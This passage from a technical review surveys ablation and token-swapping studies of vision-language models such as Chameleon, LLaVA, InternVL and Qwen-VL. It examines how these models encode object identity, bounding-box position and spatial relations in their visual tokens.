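| LLaVA-OneVision, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

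Blocking the single token hurt Chameleon's performance far more than blocking the entire image. Emu3 depends less on that token. Serra and colleagues write that blocking it cut Emu3's performance by roughly half across tasks, but the model's score for questions fell by only 16%, and blocking the image's own tokens hurt it more.

The researchers also replaced the end-of-image token's vector with one from a photograph of a different animal. This changed the predicted animal in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision. The token therefore carries the animal's identity in Chameleon and Emu3, and isn't just needed for the model to work normally.

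Serra and colleagues suggest three causes: training from scratch on both kinds of data, training to generate images, and an image encoder that captures local detail rather than meaning. Generating images isn't enough by itself, because Janus and VILA-U also do so but spread the information over many tokens, as LLaVA-OneVision does. Janus and VILA-U both started from an existing language model. Only two of the models have a relay token, which is too few to separate the other two causes.

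Further training can make such a model less dependent on the relay. When the researchers blocked the end-of-image token during this training, the model learned to pass the information through other tokens, and its performance without the relay approached the normal level.

In a model like Chameleon, stopping the final token from reading a dog's tokens would probably have little effect, because the relay token could already have collected information about the dog. Overwriting the dog's tokens at the input could still prevent identification, since the relay token gets that information from the image's tokens. Serra and colleagues didn't remove individual objects, so these predictions are untested.

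## Questions about position and spatial relations

The loss rates so far come from questions about what an image contains. Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated their removals while asking where an object was, and found that removing its tokens damaged these answers even more than it damaged naming. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu and colleagues asked how two objects relate, such as whether a dog is to the left of a bench, and found that removing an object's tokens hardly affected the answers.

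### Asking for a bounding box

To test position, Schaumlöffel and colleagues named an object and asked the model for the coordinates of its bounding box, the rectangle that encloses it. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true boxes as intersection over union. The published score averages the success rates at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so a box with an overlap of 0.75 receives two-thirds of a point.

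| Tokens overwritten | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Object without its outer ring | 31.7% | 43.7% | 72.4% |
| Object | 5.9% | 7.4% | 11.3% |
| Object and one ring | 0.7% | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| Similar share by gradient | 15.8% | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| Similar share at random | 35.1% | 45.3% | 70.5% |
| 48% at random | 25.7% | 34.4% | 59.0% |

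Overwriting the object's tokens reduced each model's box score by 83–84% of its starting value, whereas naming accuracy had fallen by 52–67%. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because a model might be able to name a dog from a faint trace of it but not draw an accurate box around it. On Pascal VOC, the box scores fell by 69–82%.

The low scores also show that the models rarely use the overwritten block as a clue. The block has roughly the object's shape, so a box drawn around it would often be nearly right. In LLaVA, an average-sized object is about six tokens wide and six high, and its block is about seven by seven. A box around that block would have an overlap of 36/49, or 0.73, and score two-thirds of a point, far more than the models did.

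Overwriting a random 48% of the tokens lowered box scores by 10 to 14 points, but naming accuracy by at most 4. Removing gradient-chosen tokens lowered box scores at least two-thirds as much as removing the object's own tokens did, but lowered naming accuracy less than half as much.

Both results would be explained if information about position is duplicated across fewer tokens than information about identity. Any half of a dog's tokens may be enough to name it, but only the tokens at its left edge show where that edge is. Removing the interior tokens has little effect, which fits this explanation.

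InternVL's two views, the thumbnail and the tiles, were nearly interchangeable for naming, but the thumbnail mattered more for position. Overwriting the object's tokens in the thumbnail lowered the position score by 36.4 points, compared with 9.7 points for the tiles. This may be because a place in the thumbnail corresponds directly to a place in the photograph, whereas the model has to combine a place in a tile with the tile's own location.

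### Shuffling tokens and enlarging objects

In a second test, Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept every token but shuffled either all visual tokens or only those of the target object. They did this between the adapter and the language model, and averaged the results over three shuffles.

| Task | Tokens shuffled | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | None | 58.1% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
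| Naming | Object's | 58.4% | 65.2% | 83.2% |
| Naming | All | 62.4% | 67.0% | 81.2% |
| Bounding box | None | 35.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Bounding box | Object's | 35.3% | 45.2% | 37.7% |
| Bounding box | All | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Shuffling all the visual tokens barely affected how well the models named objects but ruined their bounding boxes. Naming therefore depends on what the tokens contain and hardly at all on their order. The encoder had processed the intact photograph before the shuffle, so this result doesn't show that the models could recognize a dog in a photograph cut into squares and rearranged.

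For the boxes, the models seem to rely on the tokens' order. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recover each token's row and column. The classifiers worked well in the encoder's early layers but poorly in its last ones. After the adapter, they could recognize mainly the four corners. Inside the language model, their accuracy rose again. The researchers conclude that the language model reconstructs the two-dimensional grid from the one-dimensional sequence.

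They also tested whether they could make an object look larger to the model by copying randomly chosen tokens from inside it into the one or two rings of tokens around it. Because the tokens were chosen at random, an ear might appear below a mouth. They then compared the predicted boxes with true boxes enlarged by different amounts. The predictions best matched boxes enlarged by one token when one ring was filled and by two tokens when two rings were filled.

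The scoring can detect such growth. If an object covers 7 by 7 tokens, one extra ring makes the area 9 by 9. A model that kept drawing the original box would have an overlap of 49/81, or 0.60, with the enlarged one and earn a third of a point. With two rings, the overlap would be 49/121, or 0.40, and the model would earn nothing.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this mechanism containerization. They propose that the object's tokens jointly mark the area it covers, and that their arrangement within that area matters little. The shuffling results support this for LLaVA, whose boxes hardly changed when the object's tokens swapped positions. But InternVL lost 34.9 points, almost half its score, although the researchers write that localization drops "only slightly".

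If the shuffle moved tokens between the thumbnail and the tiles, the mixture of scales could explain InternVL's loss. The enlargement test doesn't settle the question, because it left the object's original tokens in place. It shows that object tokens extend the box wherever they appear next to the object, in both InternVL and LLaVA, but it doesn't show that InternVL ignores the tokens' order.

### Removing one of two related objects

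Liu and colleagues used photographs from What's Up, a benchmark in which the same objects appear in different arrangements. In one part, 206 photographs show an object beside a table or chair. In the other, 408 photographs show pairs of household objects side by side or one behind the other. The model had to choose from four options to say where a target object was relative to a reference object. The researchers also asked for both objects' boxes and then overwrote one object's tokens with the average vector. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

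| Tokens overwritten | Target's box | Reference's box | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 86.6% | 96.1% |
| Target | 19.6% | 86.3% | 94.8% |
| Target and one ring | 2.6% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Reference | 84.3% | 25.6% | 95.8% |
| Reference and one ring | 83.3% | 4.3% | 92.8% |
| Random, as many as target and ring | 83.3% | 85.7% | 94.5% |

Removing the target's tokens destroyed most of the model's ability to draw a box around the target, but the model lost only about 8 of its roughly 590 correct relation answers. Removing one ring of surrounding tokens as well raised the loss to about 39, compared with about 10 when removing the same number of random tokens.

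Liu and colleagues conclude that a model needs a coarse layout of the objects, but not their precise locations, to answer a question about their relation. The results for Qwen2.5-VL are compatible with this, but the model could also have inferred the target's position from that of the other object, the reference. Suppose a photograph shows a cup and a bowl side by side, with the pair centred in the frame. If the bowl is right of centre, the cup must be to its left, and the model can answer without any trace of the cup. Qwen2.5-VL could still locate the reference object, since that object's box score barely changed.

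This explanation works less well for the photographs with furniture, where the table or chair is usually in the centre. The photographer's framing could still reveal which side the object is on. The overwritten block could also help the models, although the bounding-box results suggest that they rarely treat it as the object.

Liu and colleagues made copies of the photographs with the target painted out, and these could be used to test directly what Qwen2.5-VL relies on. If the model still chose the right relation on those copies, it would be using the remaining object and the framing, because no token could contain information about the target. If it failed on the copies but succeeded when only the target's tokens were overwritten, the evidence would have to come from the original image's other tokens or from the block of overwritten tokens.

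The ablation apparently didn't exclude photographs in which the model could guess the target from context. Most of Qwen2.5-VL's relation accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 614 (94.79%, for instance, is 582), and the 614 photographs include every left–right photograph in the first part and every photograph in the second.

Liu and colleagues report removing the tokens of the target or the reference, but not both together. The closest test is their attention knockout, which stopped every token after the image from attending to the object tokens. Knockout in all layers lowered LLaVA-1.5 13B's relation accuracy towards chance and harmed Qwen2.5-VL more than any narrower block did. Knockout leaves open some routes that overwriting closes, so it should do less damage than overwriting the same tokens. It did more damage, which suggests that it covered both objects. If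 so, the model needs at least one object's tokens, but not both.

The LLaVA-1.5 7B results add little because the model performed at about chance level even with the intact image, choosing the right relation from four options in 24.8% of cases. Its accuracy stayed almost the same after every removal, but removal could hardly have lowered it further.

LLaVA-1.5 13B started at 40.2%. If it knew the answer for a share $k$ of the photographs and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be

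$$A = k + \frac{1-k}{4},$$

which makes $k$ about 20%. Removing the reference and its ring lowered accuracy to 36.3%, or $k$ to 15%. The published fall of 3.9 points would then mean that the model lost about a quarter of the answers that it really knew.

### Swapping the tokens of coloured squares

The background may also contain information about where objects are. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested this with generated images of three coloured squares in a row or column. For example, if the squares are red, green and blue from left to right, and the model has to name the colour of the square to the left of the green one, the correct answer is red.

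The researchers also made a second image with red and blue swapped. They replaced the red square's tokens in the first image with those from the second, and did the same for blue. The language model still received the tokens for red, green and blue in that order, but the encoder had computed the red tokens from an image with the red square on the right. If the model relied on the information the encoder had stored in those tokens, it should answer "blue".

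Swapping only the squares' tokens didn't reliably change the answer. When the researchers also swapped the strips of background above and below the squares, Qwen2-VL 7B switched its answer to blue. This happened whether they swapped the tokens at the language model's input or in any layer up to about the 24th. For each setting, they used 100 pairs of images, all of which the model had answered correctly. They found similar patterns with coloured shapes, pictures of objects, and What's Up photographs joined to show three objects.

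Swapping the strips involves far more tokens than swapping the squares. Qwen2-VL represents these images as 12 by 12 tokens. Each square is 2 by 2, so the two squares contain 8 tokens. The two strips are each four tokens wide and, if they run the full height of the image, contain 96 of its 144 tokens. Gemma 3 is a better test because its strips are no wider than the squares, but they still cover 96 of 256 tokens, compared with 18 for the squares.

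If replacing so many tokens only disrupted the model in a general way, it would probably give a mixture of wrong answers rather than consistently switch to the opposite colour. The result is therefore good evidence that the background tokens affect the answer. It is unclear whether the strips are special, though, without a test that swaps an equally large part of the background in some other shape.

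Cui, Prakash and colleagues tested five models, and the details varied:

- In Qwen3-VL 8B, swapping strips at the input had no effect, but swapping them from the language model's first layer onwards did. This model also feeds intermediate encoder vectors into its early language-model layers, which would bypass a swap at the input.
- In Gemma 3 4B, swapping strips at the input worked for rows of squares but not for columns.
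- In Pixtral 12B, the swap worked only in layers 8–17, and less clearly for most columns. This model answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly, and the researchers had 50 pairs for it instead of 100.

They also trained a classifier on the squares' tokens to predict left, middle or right, then applied it to the background. It gave whole strips of background the same label as the square in their column. In Gemma 3, the strips were visible before the encoder's first attention layer, when no patch had received information from another, so at that stage the classifier can only have detected each patch's own column. The strips therefore don't show that the background tokens contain information about the square.

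The language model can partly reconstruct the order by itself. The researchers replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the centre of an image, and took the background from an empty image. Qwen2-VL 7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, still above the 33% expected from guessing. Under these conditions, swapping only the squares' tokens did change the answer in the middle layers, apparently because the language model had by then given them its own information about order.

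Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) ran a related test on LLaVA-1.6, InternVL-3.5 and Pixtral in *Who Is Left of Whom?* They swapped the positions of two objects in a generated image and inserted visual tokens from the changed image into a run on the original. The table shows how often this reversed the answer, averaged over all layers.

| Tokens inserted | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL-3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
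| All visual tokens | 62.9% | 69.1% | 51.2% |
| Objects and their strips | 34.0% | 11.6% | 5.1% |

The rates for all tokens are well below 100% partly because the average includes late layers, where the model has already used the visual tokens. The opposite test tries to restore the original answer in a run on the changed image. In that test, strips worked better than the objects' boxes alone, and all visual tokens worked almost perfectly. Song and colleagues also found that the objects' own tokens have only a limited effect on relation answers, but in their models the information seems to extend well beyond the strips.

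Cui, Prakash and colleagues tested whether this holds for ordinary COCO photographs by strengthening the position signal in every visual token. They report that this corrected up to 55% of a model's wrong relation answers when they chose the strength for each photograph after seeing the result. When they instead used a single strength, chosen on separate photographs, it corrected 32% of Qwen2-VL 2B's left–right errors and 38% of its above–below errors, compared with 16% and 19% for random changes. These rates come from only 31 and 21 errors, so they are weak evidence that the same signal matters in natural scenes.

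### Position from the encoder and position from token order

If the encoder spreads position information across the image, changing its record of where each patch lies should change relation answers even if the tokens stay in order. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, tested this by mirroring the encoder's position code, which tells it the row and column of each patch. In a grid of $W$ columns, the patch in column $w$ received the code for column

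$$w' = W - 1 - w,$$

while its pixels stayed where they were. The researchers then compared the model's answer with its answer for a photograph that really was flipped.

On 383 left–right questions, the two answers agreed in 93.2% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 89.6% for Qwen3-VL 4B and 84.3% for InternVL3 2B. Without the mirroring, they agreed in 6% to 20% of cases. Reordering the columns of tokens in the language model instead changed at most 3% of the answers.

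Some of these changes could come from disrupting the encoder, since there are only two possible answers. Random rearrangements of the code reversed 60–74% of answers when they reversed the order of the two objects, and 19–50% when they kept it. Reversing the order therefore matters, but it doesn't account for the whole effect.

These models seem to take left and right mainly from the encoder, whereas LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 failed to draw boxes once their tokens were shuffled. This difference may come from the questions, the models or the interventions, since mirroring the token order leaves it more regular than shuffling does. LLaVA-1.5 may also use token order to judge spatial relations. Cui, Yang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that shuffling its tokens barely changed its accuracy on the benchmark they used, but sharply lowered it on generated images where the model couldn't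 guess the answer from the kinds of objects shown.

Inside the language model, information about each object's location also reaches the words that name the object in the question. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), swapping the vectors at the two object names shifted the model's answers on COCO images, while swapping those at the same number of other words had little effect. Song and colleagues reversed 75–94% of answers by changing only the location information at the object names in each model's most sensitive layer. The model could therefore compare the two locations stored at the names even if an object's own visual tokens were missing, provided it had obtained those locations from other tokens.

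### Which questions the identification result covers

Removing an object's tokens impairs bounding-box prediction even more than identification. But the predicted box also depends on the tokens' order, so evidence that a model can name an object from a set of tokens doesn't show that it can locate the object from them.

It probably extends to questions about one object's colour or shape, because Fan and colleagues found that a single token often holds an object's colour and shape together with its identity. A removal study would still have to test this with questions the model can't answer from general knowledge, such as the colour of a car rather than a banana.

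This test of how a model identifies an object doesn't extend to relations between objects. If a model correctly answers "Is the cup to the left of the bowl?" after a researcher overwrites the cup's tokens, the researcher can't conclude that the model still recognizes the cup. The model may still answer the question correctly even when it can no longer name the cup.
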